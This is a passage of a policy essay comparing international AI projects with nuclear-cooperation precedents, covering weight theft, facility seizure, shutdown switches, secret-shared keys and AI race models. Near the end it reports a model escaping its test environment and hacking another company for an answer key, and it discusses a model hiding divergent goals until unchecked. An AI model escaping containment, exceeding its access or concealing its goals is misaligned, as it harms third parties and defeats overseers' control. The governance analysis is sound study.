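In June 2004, four months after Khan confessed on television to illegal nuclear dealings, the head of the IAEA appointed an international group of experts to study joint nuclear plants. Its members included Americans, Russians, Iranians, Israelis, Indians and Pakistanis. Their report, *Multilateral Approaches to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2005), found that a multinational staff makes it harder to divert nuclear material, as long as the staff do not collude. The group also warned that joint work can spread the expertise needed to make weapons.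 It defended Eurochemic as a successful training centre but considered it a poor model for preventing proliferation, because its purpose was to transfer technology and its members could develop the same technology at home.

The experts compared Urenco with Eurodif, an enrichment company founded by France, Italy, Spain, Belgium and Iran. Eurodif had one plant, in France, and only France had access to the sensitive technology. The other countries received enriched uranium in proportion to the money they invested. The group thought Urenco's model was suitable for partners that had already developed their own know-how, and Eurodif's was better for partners that mostly had not.

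An AI facility could copy Eurodif by letting members use its models through an interface while keeping the methods and weights to itself. Staff from most members would then have little to take home, but their governments would also see much less of the facility's work. Similarly, when Eurodif needed to replace its old technology, its investors could not examine the new technology in detail and had to rely on France's confidential assessment of the technical risks. A rival government that joined an AI facility to learn how far the other side had advanced would find such limited access hard to accept.

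### Does civilian help lead to weapons?

In *Spreading Temptation* (2009), Matthew Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. He found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start nuclear weapons programmes and to build a bomb, especially if they also faced security threats. He argues that such help makes a weapons programme look cheaper and more achievable.

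In 2014, Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow studied the technical assistance that the IAEA gives its member states. They found that countries receiving assistance related to the nuclear fuel cycle, which includes enrichment and reprocessing, were more likely to seek nuclear weapons. Much of the IAEA's other assistance is in fields such as medicine and farming, from which a country learns little about making bombs.

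Nicholas Miller, however, found in 2017 that countries with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely than others to seek or acquire weapons. He accepted that such programmes improve a country's technical ability, but argued that they also discourage proliferation politically. Other governments are more likely to notice a weapons programme in a country whose nuclear industry they already watch. The country also has more to lose from sanctions if its power stations depend on foreign fuel and equipment.

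The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest, because they measure different things. Fuhrmann counted agreements, Brown and Kaplow examined assistance from one organisation, and Miller looked at energy programmes. A country can sign several agreements without building a power station. All three studies also have few cases, since only ten countries have built nuclear weapons. Cause and effect are hard to separate because a government that already wants a bomb has a reason to ask for civilian help first. Researchers can allow for the threats a country faces but cannot observe its private intentions.

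The finding about the fuel cycle is the most worrying one for a shared AI facility, because the facility would teach its members how to build the most capable systems, not just how to use them. Miller's argument suggests a way to limit the danger. Members that depended on the facility for computing power or access to its models would lose these if their partners caught them cheating. But this threat is much weaker against a member that already has the weights, since it can keep using the model without its partners.

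### Stealing a finished model

A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes, which fits in the memory of 25 H100 chips at 80 gigabytes each. An intelligence agency that stole the model could start using it with a few dozen chips and suitable software, though serving millions of users would take far more chips.

The thief could also pass the model on more easily than Khan could sell centrifuges. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges from his network, about a million parts in all, and in October 2003 authorities intercepted a ship carrying enough for 1,000. Customs officers have little chance of intercepting a file. The stolen model would become outdated as the facility released better ones, but whoever held it could train it further.

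AI companies have struggled to protect their weights. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, defined five levels of security for AI developers. In September 2024 Belfield wrote that no company had reached the third, which should be enough to stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees. The top two are for defence against states. Hastings-Woodhouse cites RAND's conclusion that companies without government help may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

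A later report by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, was similarly pessimistic. According to Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, the report found that neither the leading laboratories nor their data centres could withstand attacks by states. Officials and operators told its investigators that attackers had already stolen intellectual property from one large American data centre. Some of the evidence came from former insiders, and OpenAI said that claims about its weaknesses appeared outdated. Security may have improved since these assessments, but if rival states were members of a shared facility, the governments most capable of stealing the weights would have people working inside it.

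### When the host keeps the site

In the IAEA group's account of breakout, the host creates a political emergency, expels the foreign staff, leaves the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and runs the plant alone. The group thought this less likely at a joint plant than at a national one, because the host would alienate its partners and might face retaliation. Expelling the staff would also warn other governments, and the group hoped they would have about three months to respond. It suggested that hosts could also give up their right to leave the treaty, or promise in advance to return equipment.

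Urenco divided its work among its member countries, which made it difficult for any of them to operate independently. After a reorganisation in 1993, it concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacturing in the Netherlands and research in Germany. A country that left could keep running the plant on its territory, but would have trouble making centrifuges for a new one. The supply of AI chips gives America's partners similar leverage. If the United States seized a joint facility, the Netherlands could withhold chipmaking machines and Taiwan could withhold chips.

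But this kind of retaliation works slowly. The IAEA group estimated that an enrichment plant might need a few months to produce enough uranium for a bomb, so the partners would have some time to act. A host that seized a data centre with a working model could use the model the same day, and might not need new chips for several years.

The nuclear experts' advice on where to build is also hard to apply to AI. They associated the risks of breakout and secret parallel programmes with hosts that did not already have the technology. A declared plant would give such a country know-how and cover for suspicious purchases. The same reasoning would favour putting an AI facility in the United States or China. But a country with nuclear weapons gains little from seizing another enrichment plant, whereas the leading AI power could gain a monopoly by seizing the only laboratory allowed to build frontier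 models.

A small neutral host would have different weaknesses. Singapore, which Hausenloy and colleagues suggest for MAGIC, would struggle to defend the facility or replace its chips if it seized the site. It might also be unable to stop a larger country from taking the site by force. The IAEA group considered giving joint plants extraterritorial status, so that the host's laws would only partly apply. That would make a seizure clearly illegal but not physically harder.

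A government could also carry out a seizure through legal powers, without soldiers. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act lets the US government control the distribution of essential supplies and compel companies to accept contracts it considers necessary for national defence. Using these powers fully could have much the same effect as nationalising frontier AI companies, although experts dispute whether the government could do this in practice. If a joint project had hired an American company, the US government might redirect the company's work without formally leaving the treaty.

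### Spreading the chips and sharing the switches

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI proposal includes safeguards against an American takeover. It would put half the project's chips in the United States and half in other founding countries, give the leaders of all nine founders access to shutdown switches, and encrypt the model weights so that unlocking them would require two-thirds of the founders.

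Spreading the chips across countries would limit how much a host could seize, but losing access to the rest might not matter much to the United States. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, halving the available compute would set progress back by less than five months. The US government could also take over other chips at home. Abecassis and colleagues estimated that in October 2025 the United States had nearly fourteen times as much AI computing capacity as the other G7 countries combined. Spreading the chips would mainly benefit the remaining partners, who would keep enough to continue working. The United States could not take those chips without attacking its allies. This protection would still work while a model was running. But every site that held a complete copy of the weights would be another place to steal them from.

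The shutdown switches would act directly on a running model. If a switch works by sending a stop command, the host can block it by cutting the cable. A better design would make the chips stop unless they regularly received fresh permission from the founders, so cutting the cable would stop them too. The host would then have to break the mechanism, which would be easier with the chips in its possession and expert engineers to work on them. It could also secretly copy the weights in advance to other chips that the switches did not control.

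If any one of the nine founders could use a switch alone, a mistake, a hacker or a blackmailer at any of them could halt the project. If each founder had a 1% chance of causing a wrongful shutdown in a given year, the chance of at least one would be about 9%.

Forethought doubts that the United States would accept such switches. A footnote in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, another copy of its proposal, suggests a milder option in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own. The United States would then keep its own chips whatever its partners did. Destroying chips is also irreversible, so a founder with uncertain evidence of a takeover might hesitate until it was too late.

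### Weights that no country can unlock alone

The footnotes also suggest Shamir's Secret Sharing as a way to divide the weights. The project could encrypt the weights with a long number, the key, and divide the key among the founders. In the simplest case, any two people can recover the key. The key is the height at which a straight line on a graph crosses the vertical axis, and each person gets one point on the line. Two people can use their points to draw the line and find the key, but lines through a single point can cross the axis at any height, so one point reveals nothing about the key.

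For nine founders, of whom any six can unlock the weights, the line becomes a curve:

f(x) = K + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵

K is the key, and the other coefficients of the polynomial f are random. Each founder receives the value of f at a different point. Six values determine f and therefore K, while five reveal nothing about K. (A real system does this arithmetic on a finite set of numbers.) The Five Eyes would be one share short of unlocking the model, just as they would be one vote short on major decisions. The other four founders could keep the model locked permanently by refusing to cooperate or losing their shares.

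This would protect a stored model well, since a host that seized the building would still lack the key. But chips must read a model's weights to run it, so once six founders had unlocked the model, readable copies would be in the memory of chips on American territory. A host could wait until the model was running before seizing the building. The founders could not prevent this by unlocking the weights separately for each training step, because the chips change the weights continually for weeks or months.

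Some chips can decrypt data inside a protected area and keep it from leaving. This helps against hackers and dishonest technicians, but researchers with physical access have broken several protections of this kind, and a host would have ample physical access. Software can also run a model while its weights stay encrypted, but this is far too slow for frontier models.

The founders could instead divide the running model. A model consists of layers that process data in sequence, so chips in different countries could each hold some of the layers and pass on the intermediate results. No country would then have the whole model, even while it was running. This would slow the model down. A signal takes about 60 milliseconds to travel 6,000 kilometres through optical fibre and back. If data has to make this trip for every fragment of a word the model writes, the model can produce at most about 16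 fragments a second in each conversation. A host that seized its part would have to train a replacement for the rest, though this might cost much less than training a whole model from scratch.

The switches and the encrypted weights would work better together than separately. The memory that holds a running model loses its contents when the power goes off, so a shutdown would leave the host with only encrypted copies, provided the project had encrypted every backup. The shutdown would have to be fast, because a connection carrying 100 gigabits a second can copy two terabytes in under three minutes. Limiting the site's outgoing connections to a thousandth of that speed would increase the copying time to nearly two days, but a host in control of the building could install faster connections.

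### One site or many laboratories

Forethought acknowledges that involving more countries could make security harder, but it expects model weights to be easier to protect if one project has a monopoly. Belfield makes a similar case for an American-led project with allies, which would move frontier training into a few heavily guarded facilities. When a reader worried that an international project would spread its technology, Forethought replied that the project could limit its membership, impose strict security on its contractors and share less technical information than Intelsat did. It added that some spread might be good, because it would keep one country from holding all the power.

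Which effect is larger depends on how trustworthy the members are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five separate laboratories each have a 10% chance of having their weights stolen in a given year. The chance of at least one theft is 41%. Now suppose one joint site replaces all five and faces the same 10% risk from outsiders, but each of its nine members might also steal the weights. If the chance is 3% per member, the total risk is 32%, lower than with five laboratories. At 5% per member, it is 43%, slightly higher than with five laboratories.

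This comparison favours a joint site only if the separate laboratories close. If members keep their own, the joint site is one more target. A theft would also do more harm if the joint site had the best model in the world, and sabotage would stop everyone's work at once. Gladstone AI described an attack costing as little as $20,000 that could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

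For a group of close allies, the risk from each member might well be low enough to make one site safer. That would be much harder to claim of the United States and China. Goldstein and Salib avoid part of the problem by giving both countries the model, so neither would need to steal it from their joint laboratory. But they do not say where the laboratory would train its models, and that choice would largely determine which country could seize it.

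## Destabilising capabilities that nobody hides

A capability is destabilising when its arrival, or expected arrival, gives some state a strong reason to race, strike first or seize control. Suppose a shared facility has secured its model weights, nobody has seized the site, and inspectors have found no secret projects. Its members then announce that they expect to have a model within a year that can do all the work of AI researchers. Every government now knows what is coming, and many will be more frightened than before. States outside the facility might try to build the same thing faster, or attack the data centre. Members might fight over who gives the model its orders, and the model might not obey any of them.

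A state can have good reason to attack even if it understands its rival perfectly. As an invented example, suppose it could win 40% of what is in dispute by fighting today, but losses from the war would cancel out half of that. Fighting is then worth 20%. If it expects to keep only 5% once its rival has superintelligence, it does better to fight now. Both sides would prefer a peaceful settlement that left the first state with 25%, but the rival could break that settlement once it was strong enough. Better information does not solve this problem, which the political scientist James Fearon analysed in 1995.

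### How much safety a leader can afford

A race can be dangerous without any fighting, because competitors save time by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this with teams that differ in capability. Each team chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is also the chance that its AI will work without causing a disaster. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

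Now suppose there are two teams, both know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can overtake only by choosing slightly less than s − D, which is then also its chance of success. If it lets the leader win, it can expect s(1 − e). The laggard therefore holds back as long as

s(1 − e) ≥ s − D

which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. This is the formula in the paper, with safety capped at 1.

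| Leader's advantage (D) | Enmity (e) | Most safety the leader can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 1 | 0% |
| 0.05 | 1 | 0.05 | 95% |

No team in this table is mistaken about anything. In the last row, both teams take such risks because they can see that they are almost level.

The calculation uses the laggard's enmity but not the leader's. A leader can therefore become safer by making its victory easier for the laggard to accept, for example by promising it a share of the benefits. Halving the laggard's enmity helps as much as doubling the lead. Armstrong and colleagues mention joint projects and shared technology as ways to reduce enmity, and this is the best argument for a shared facility in their model.

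They also asked whether the teams would be safer if they knew less. Each team draws its capability at random from a range between 0 and μ. A larger μ means that skill matters more and cutting corners matters less. For two teams, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| μ | e | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
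| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |

Complete ignorance is safest, but no modern AI company is ignorant of its own abilities, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns. A team that knows only its own capability takes large risks when it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only if its rival is weak too. Teams that know each other's capability take large risks whenever they are closely matched. Both situations become rarer as μ grows, but the chance that both teams are weak falls faster than the chance that they are closely matched. Publicity therefore makes most of these races more dangerous, but it makes the one in the fourth row safer because enmity there is moderate and cutting corners would otherwise be very tempting.

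### When it helps to know the gap

In that model the team with the highest score always wins, whereas real research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, add a number m for how decisive a lead is. If one state's score is higher by d, its chance of winning is

1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

With a lead of 0.3, the chance is 57% if m is 1, 86% if m is 6 and almost 100% if m is 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, as in the older model, and the laggard's approaches (1 − e) × D/e. With D = 0.3 and e = 0.5, the leader chooses 0.6 and the laggard 0.3. Their scores are then equal, and the laggard gains nothing by taking more risk.

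When luck plays a large part, cutting corners on safety gains a state little, and a state that can see it is far behind has little reason to do it. In an example with e at 0.9 and μ at 1.44, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge was safer than private knowledge when m was below about 6, and more dangerous above that. They expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which approach will work, and more decisive near the end. If they are right, a facility that shows outsiders its progress could make a race safer for years and then more dangerous in the last months.

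The early missile race illustrates the danger of private knowledge. In the late 1950s Nikita Khrushchev boasted of missile production that did not exist, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of missiles by 1959. The United States built its own as fast as it could. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Accurate public figures might have prevented much of this buildup. In the space race, however, public information sped up competition. The launch of Sputnik in October 1957 showed the world that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States prioritised its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later. These cases fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it, and nobody can measure m for a race still under way.

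Another result is that both sides take fewer precautions if the loser's experiments can also cause a disaster, because each gets only part of the benefit of its own care. This applies closely to AI, since a model may escape and cause harm during research, before its developer has won anything. Merging two projects into one would remove one source of such accidents, provided both sides really closed their own projects.

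### A coalition without China

A facility shared by the United States and its allies would probably increase their lead over China. It might also increase China's enmity, because the prize would be larger and China would have no part in it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the United States alone leads by 0.2 and China's enmity, e, is 0.6. The leader can then maintain a safety level of 0.33. If a merger with its allies raises the lead to 0.3 but e rises to 1, safety falls to 0.30 despite the larger lead.

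Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives China good reason to think that such a coalition would be very valuable to whoever controlled it. It argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it. The project's board would decide whom the AI obeys. If the AI then improved itself quickly, the project could gain enough of an advantage to disarm other armies without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building superintelligence. Forethought calls this speculative but thinks it plausible enough to plan for.

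It also notes that excluded states might respond by stealing the weights, cutting corners on safety or attacking the project. It therefore argues that they should receive major benefits and credible assurances that the project will respect their sovereignty, though it expresses reluctance to give authoritarian governments much formal power.

That proposal depends mostly on the promise being credible. Suppose a promised share of the benefits would reduce China's e from 1 to 0.4 if the coalition kept its word, and China thinks there is a 50% chance that it will. China's expected e is then 0.7. With a lead of 0.3, the coalition can maintain safety of 0.43, compared with 0.75 if China believed the promise completely. The promise is needed because the project might become powerful enough to be a world government, but a project that powerful could also break the promise, so China would find it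 hard to believe. Benefits that China can hold from the start, such as chips on its own territory, would reassure it more than future dividends.

Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* examines a related bargain, in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. Sometimes both sides do better by keeping this bargain than by breaking it, so nobody has to enforce it. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that a laggard that is only moderately hostile or not very capable does not use a risky technology before catching up. Both results support sharing benefits with a rival that cannot have a vote.

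Others would rather increase the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI because authoritarian governments could use the best models for automated repression, and that America should not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. In the model, a large enough lead makes the leader safe, whatever the laggard feels, but with e at 1 the lead must be 1, more than three times the one in these examples. The model also excludes attacks by the laggard.

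### What Plan A offers Beijing

The Consortium in *AI 2040* would reduce China's enmity by letting China catch up. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose team wrote the scenario, explained the bargain in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with the careers charity 80,000 Hours. The United States would keep some of its lead in compute but give up its lead in algorithms, because companies would have to publish theirs. He calls giving up the lead in algorithms a serious concession and one reason China might sign.

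He does not think China would sign today. He believes its leaders do not take loss of control over AI very seriously and think time is on their side. They might change their minds after more accidents, or once they realised that American chips would keep them behind until superintelligence arrived. The AI Futures Project's *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* also argues that the present course is terrible for China and that its leaders will come to see this.

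Friedman objects that this treats a disagreement as a lack of information. Chinese leaders might understand the risks perfectly and still prefer weaker AI that they control to stronger AI under a regime that exposes their research and limits their military. The Party considers technological self-reliance essential to its security. Friedman adds that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. Kokotajlo answers that negotiators can adjust the terms until both sides are content. He assumes that some set of terms would satisfy both, which is the point in dispute.

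The American concession on compute is larger than Kokotajlo's description suggests. According to Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, the United States has 80% of the world's compute before the deal and China has 8%. By 2040 their shares are 35% and 20%, so the United States goes from having ten times as much compute as China to having less than twice as much.

Plan A would thus put the two rivals close together and let each see the other's progress. In the race models, this is the most dangerous position when enmity is high. Plan A's defenders can reply that those models leave out agreements. Two sides that can see each other's research can also agree to be careful and notice when the other stops being careful. Armstrong and colleagues make the same point about friendlier teams, and Emery-Xu and colleagues note that information plays a different role when agreements are possible.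 The safety of Plan A therefore depends on the deal surviving. According to Friedman, Plan A's designers estimated about a 48% chance that the deal would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

A collapse of Plan A would be worse than no deal in one important respect, which is how fast AI could then improve itself. Under the plan, chips would keep accumulating while governments held back the software. Forethought calculates that the world would have about 100 times as much compute by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase would make a runaway period of AI self-improvement about five times faster. A period that would have lasted a year without the deal would last two weeks after a collapse in 2033 and less than a day after one in 2040. Everyone would know these chips existed, so every government would have a reason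 to defect before another did.

To prevent this, each country would be able to destroy the other's new data centres if the deal broke down. Forethought doubts that governments would do it. China would leave American data centres alone so that its own survived, just as a nuclear power refrains from attacking so that it is spared. The countries would also have to destroy chip factories and the robots that could rebuild them, which by then would be most of the economy. China would have another reason to hesitate, because each country would be left with chips stored elsewhere, returning China to a ten-to-one disadvantage. Friedman fears instead that a false alarm could lead one side to destroy or seize the other's data centres too soon.

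Forethought suggests stopping the growth of compute and letting software improve slowly. If the deal then failed, the race would be less explosive. But new software leaks to secret projects more easily than chips do, and large models that reason in readable text may be safer than smaller ones that do not. Forethought is unsure which approach is better, but it prefers to start with software because governments could add chips later but would find it very hard to get rid of them.

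### Who gives the orders

A facility that included every major power would have no outside rival, but its members would still have to decide whom the AI obeys. As AI runs more of the economy and the armed forces, whoever controls the AI increasingly controls them too. A member willing to share a particle accelerator might fight over control of the AI, and it could do so without hiding anything.

Forethought would give control to a coalition of democracies, under a temporary arrangement with fixed voting weights. The weights have to be fixed because if votes followed population, a country with advanced AI might quickly increase its population, for instance by creating digital citizens, and could then outvote everyone else. Fixed weights would become less and less representative as populations changed, a problem Forethought acknowledges but does not solve.

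Forethought argues against including every country partly on arithmetical grounds. Moving from a dictator to a coalition that represents a hundred million people multiplies the number represented by a hundred million, while moving from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only ten or so. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern. In the countries most likely to join the project, 31% agreed. These figures bear on the values that a project would represent, but they are weak evidence about whether the excluded billions, some of them in countries with nuclear weapons, would accept the result.

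Kokotajlo would rather not have a single project. He fears a struggle between a president and the head of an AI company over who controls the most capable systems, and he wants several companies in several countries to have similarly capable AI. That alone would not prevent the scenario he describes, in which a dozen chief executives and three presidents get together. Plan A's publication rule would help here too, because outside experts could check the training methods for a hidden bias or a secret loyalty to one leader.

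Séb Krier, who has worked for the British government, thinks Plan A would give governments the tools of repression, such as devices that monitor data centre networks and the power to shut down most training. In his view, the system is designed to catch countries that break the deal and does little to stop the governments running it from abusing it. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the US government can already inspect data centres, commandeer companies and block the release of models, and that Plan A would let the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now.

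That reply is more convincing for training than for use. Plan A would keep the data centres that serve customers private, so a government could take an honestly trained model and have it track political opponents without publishing anything. Kokotajlo accepts that transparency is not enough and adds other measures, such as payments to every citizen and AI advisers that help voters notice when they are losing power.

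A shared facility could copy the most useful part of this without publishing its methods to the world. If staff from several countries examined all the training data and the changes to each model, any one member would find it hard to give the AI a secret loyalty. But this would protect members only from one another. If their governments agreed to use the AI against everyone else, or against their own citizens, the arrangement would help them do it.

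### An AI that no member controls

International ownership would not by itself make AI safer, as some supporters of shared facilities assume, because it does not change how a model behaves. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, MIRI, 2025) argues that nobody, including regulators and international bodies, knows how to give advanced AI human values. Developers do not write a model's goals by hand and cannot reliably read them from its weights.

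Two incidents at OpenAI in 2026 show how control can fail during research. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, a model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. Later that year, a research model gained limited internet access. Neither failure depended on who owned the company, so an international laboratory using the same methods could have had the same accidents.

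The best reply is that a single project can pause without losing its lead to a rival, so it loses only time. In the race model, a team without competitors has no reason to choose less than full safety, but the model assumes that a team can achieve full safety by going more slowly. If the safest AI that anyone can build today has a 60% chance of causing a disaster, a monopoly that goes ahead faces that risk too. It reduces the risk only if it waits and research in the meantime makes AI safer.

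How long it would have to wait is unclear. Kokotajlo thinks a few months would be far too short, and that even a decade would probably not be enough for human researchers without trustworthy AI to help them. One reason is that a capable model might recognise that its goals differ from its developers' and hide this until it no longer needed to. Tests would then show nothing wrong, so a facility might see no reason to stop even if it could.

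OpenAI's response to the second incident gives some evidence about stopping. The company reports in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models constantly test the containment. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. Axios had reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks.

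OpenAI stopped twice in late summer and autumn, in the middle of a fierce race, so a developer does not need a monopoly to pause briefly. But eleven days is a small part of a lead measured in months, and OpenAI stopped after a visible failure that it had a clear way to repair. Nobody has yet tested whether a developer would stop for a year because its researchers had doubts they could not prove. A shared facility would be in a better position to stop for that long, although governments that had paid for it and closed their own laboratories might be impatient for results.

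The AI Futures Project has also run about 100 war games in which people play governments and companies. Kokotajlo says that the players representing the United States and China quite often agreed to shut AI down, usually after a superintelligent system had already escaped. Players face no real consequences, so this is weak evidence of what governments would do. But it suggests that being able to shut AI down is of little use if leaders wait until they are certain of the danger.

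### Stopping without a joint laboratory

If the main advantage of a shared facility is that it can stop development, governments might get the same benefit more directly by agreeing to stop. MIRI's agreement is meant to do this. Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China lead an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. The agreement would limit training and research, and nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips outside a monitored site. People could keep using existing AI, and developers could still build specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

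Scher and colleagues reject a halt by one country alone. If only the United States stopped, they think a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. A halt by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might last a couple of years. They argue for a halt because of the risk of human extinction, and consider even a 10% chance unacceptable. A halt would also remove the incentive for states to race and for members of a shared facility to quarrel over command. But the world would give up many benefits of better AI, and the United States would lose its lead.

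A halt would leave the chips in place, and Scher and colleagues admit that a country that abandoned the agreement might build superintelligence quickly. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories that make them, such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Scher and colleagues decided against this to keep the benefits of today's AI. Forethought's worry about accumulating chips therefore also applies to the halt, though the ban on research would leave a country that broke the agreement with fewer new methods to use.

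Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposes something much milder in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). American legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the laboratories. The government could block dangerous training. After developing a much stronger model, a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that it would serve the companies it regulates.

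| | Exclusive shared facility | MIRI's halt | Amodei's pacing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may develop frontier AI | The facility | Nobody, until it is safe | Existing companies |
| What stops a dangerous project | A decision by the members | The ban itself | A government order or a fixed wait |
| What China must do | Join and close its own projects | Stop and accept inspection | Nothing at first |
| Main danger | Members fight over command or refuse to stop | A state breaks the ban | Rivals abroad catch up |

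Pacing is the easiest of the three to begin, because one country can start alone. How far it would set the United States back depends on what China does. If China is six months behind and doesn't slow down, two 90-day waits could use up the American lead. The loss would probably be smaller, since companies could do other work while they waited. Kokotajlo also thinks that Chinese progress relies heavily on American progress, so slowing American progress would slow China's too. He now favours regulating at home first and then inviting China to match the rules. That would work only while China was still behind, and it would not give anyone the years that MIRI thinks necessary.

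MIRI's plan allows for a joint project, but governments would build it after they had stopped racing, whereas most proposals for a shared facility rely on it to stop the race. Scher and colleagues list a cautious, globally monitored AI project among the possible conditions for ending the halt, along with years of proven success in making AI safe.

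## Open publication compared with a shared facility

Governments can also learn about each other's AI from what developers publish. Anyone can read a paper on the day it appears, and governments don't have to sign a treaty or agree on a site first. In 2017 outsiders could learn a good deal this way. Bostrom noted in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it online.

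Authors choose what to include, so a company may publish fifty papers and withhold the most important one, and readers would have no way of knowing. A scientist on the staff of a shared facility might notice that a report leaves out a failed test, but people outside the facility would depend on what its members released. Publication informs far more people than a shared facility does, but less reliably.

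### What a developer can publish

Developers can publish some parts of their work and keep others secret.

| What the developer publishes | What readers can do with it | What readers still do not know |
|---|---|---|
| Findings, such as that a method works at all | Stop wondering whether it is possible | How to do it |
| Methods | Repeat the work, if they have the skill and the chips | Whether the developer has a better method |
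| Code | Repeat the work faster and with less skill | Which data and settings the developer used |
| Weights | Run, test and alter the model | Whether the developer has a stronger model |
| Safety test results | Judge some of the model's risks | Which tests the developer skipped or left out |
| Running records of research | Follow experiments as they happen | What happens on computers without such records |

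Bostrom imagined going further than running records by putting webcams and microphones in the laboratory so that outsiders could follow research meetings. These outsiders would then see almost as much as a shared facility's own staff, but only at the laboratories that took part.

People gain most from a publication when they are skilled enough to use the result but not to have discovered it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone". A new scientific idea mainly helps strong teams, while code mainly helps weaker ones, because a strong team can write its own after reading the paper. Published model weights help people who cannot afford to train a model. A major power's covert project would probably have excellent engineers but too few chips, so it would gain little from code, a lot from a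 method that saves compute, and even more from a finished model.

### The secret that physicists could not keep

In 1939 physicists had to decide for themselves what to publish about nuclear fission, because governments had not yet taken control of the subject. Weart's *Scientists with a secret* reconstructs what they did from their letters and later interviews. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had worried for years about a chain reaction, in which each splitting nucleus releases neutrons that split others. In 1935 he had already proposed that nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only among themselves. British colleagues thought his chain reaction was unworkable, which it was at the time, and that secrecy was alien to science.

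News of the fission of uranium reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each fission released more than one neutron, so the number of neutrons released was the result he most wanted to keep from Germany. When he suggested secrecy to Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, promising to cable if the Americans agreed on anything. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot but did not mention secrecy. No cable arrived, and in March Joliot's team published its finding that fission releases neutrons.

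That month German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia, and Szilard and his friends tried again. They asked physicists to submit papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but to delay publication. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange the manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists promised support, Niels Bohr went along despite his doubts, and Fermi reluctantly held back his own group's results.

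Joliot refused. Weart found that Joliot's team believed in open science, expected others to publish first and needed the credit to raise money for research on nuclear power. They also thought copies of the manuscripts would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. A mistaken American press release had made it seem that a group in Washington had already announced the team's discovery. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the official American history, mentions only a letter that had already appeared in an American journal as a reason for the refusal.

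On 22 April the French published their estimate that each fission released three or four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany warned their governments, which began to support research, and the paper may have had the same effect in the Soviet Union.

One refusal was enough to end the secrecy pact. If ten groups each have a 90% chance of keeping a secret, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten keep it is only about 35%. By contrast, a group that breaks a promise to publish withholds only its own results, but readers may never find out.

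### How secrecy succeeded in 1940

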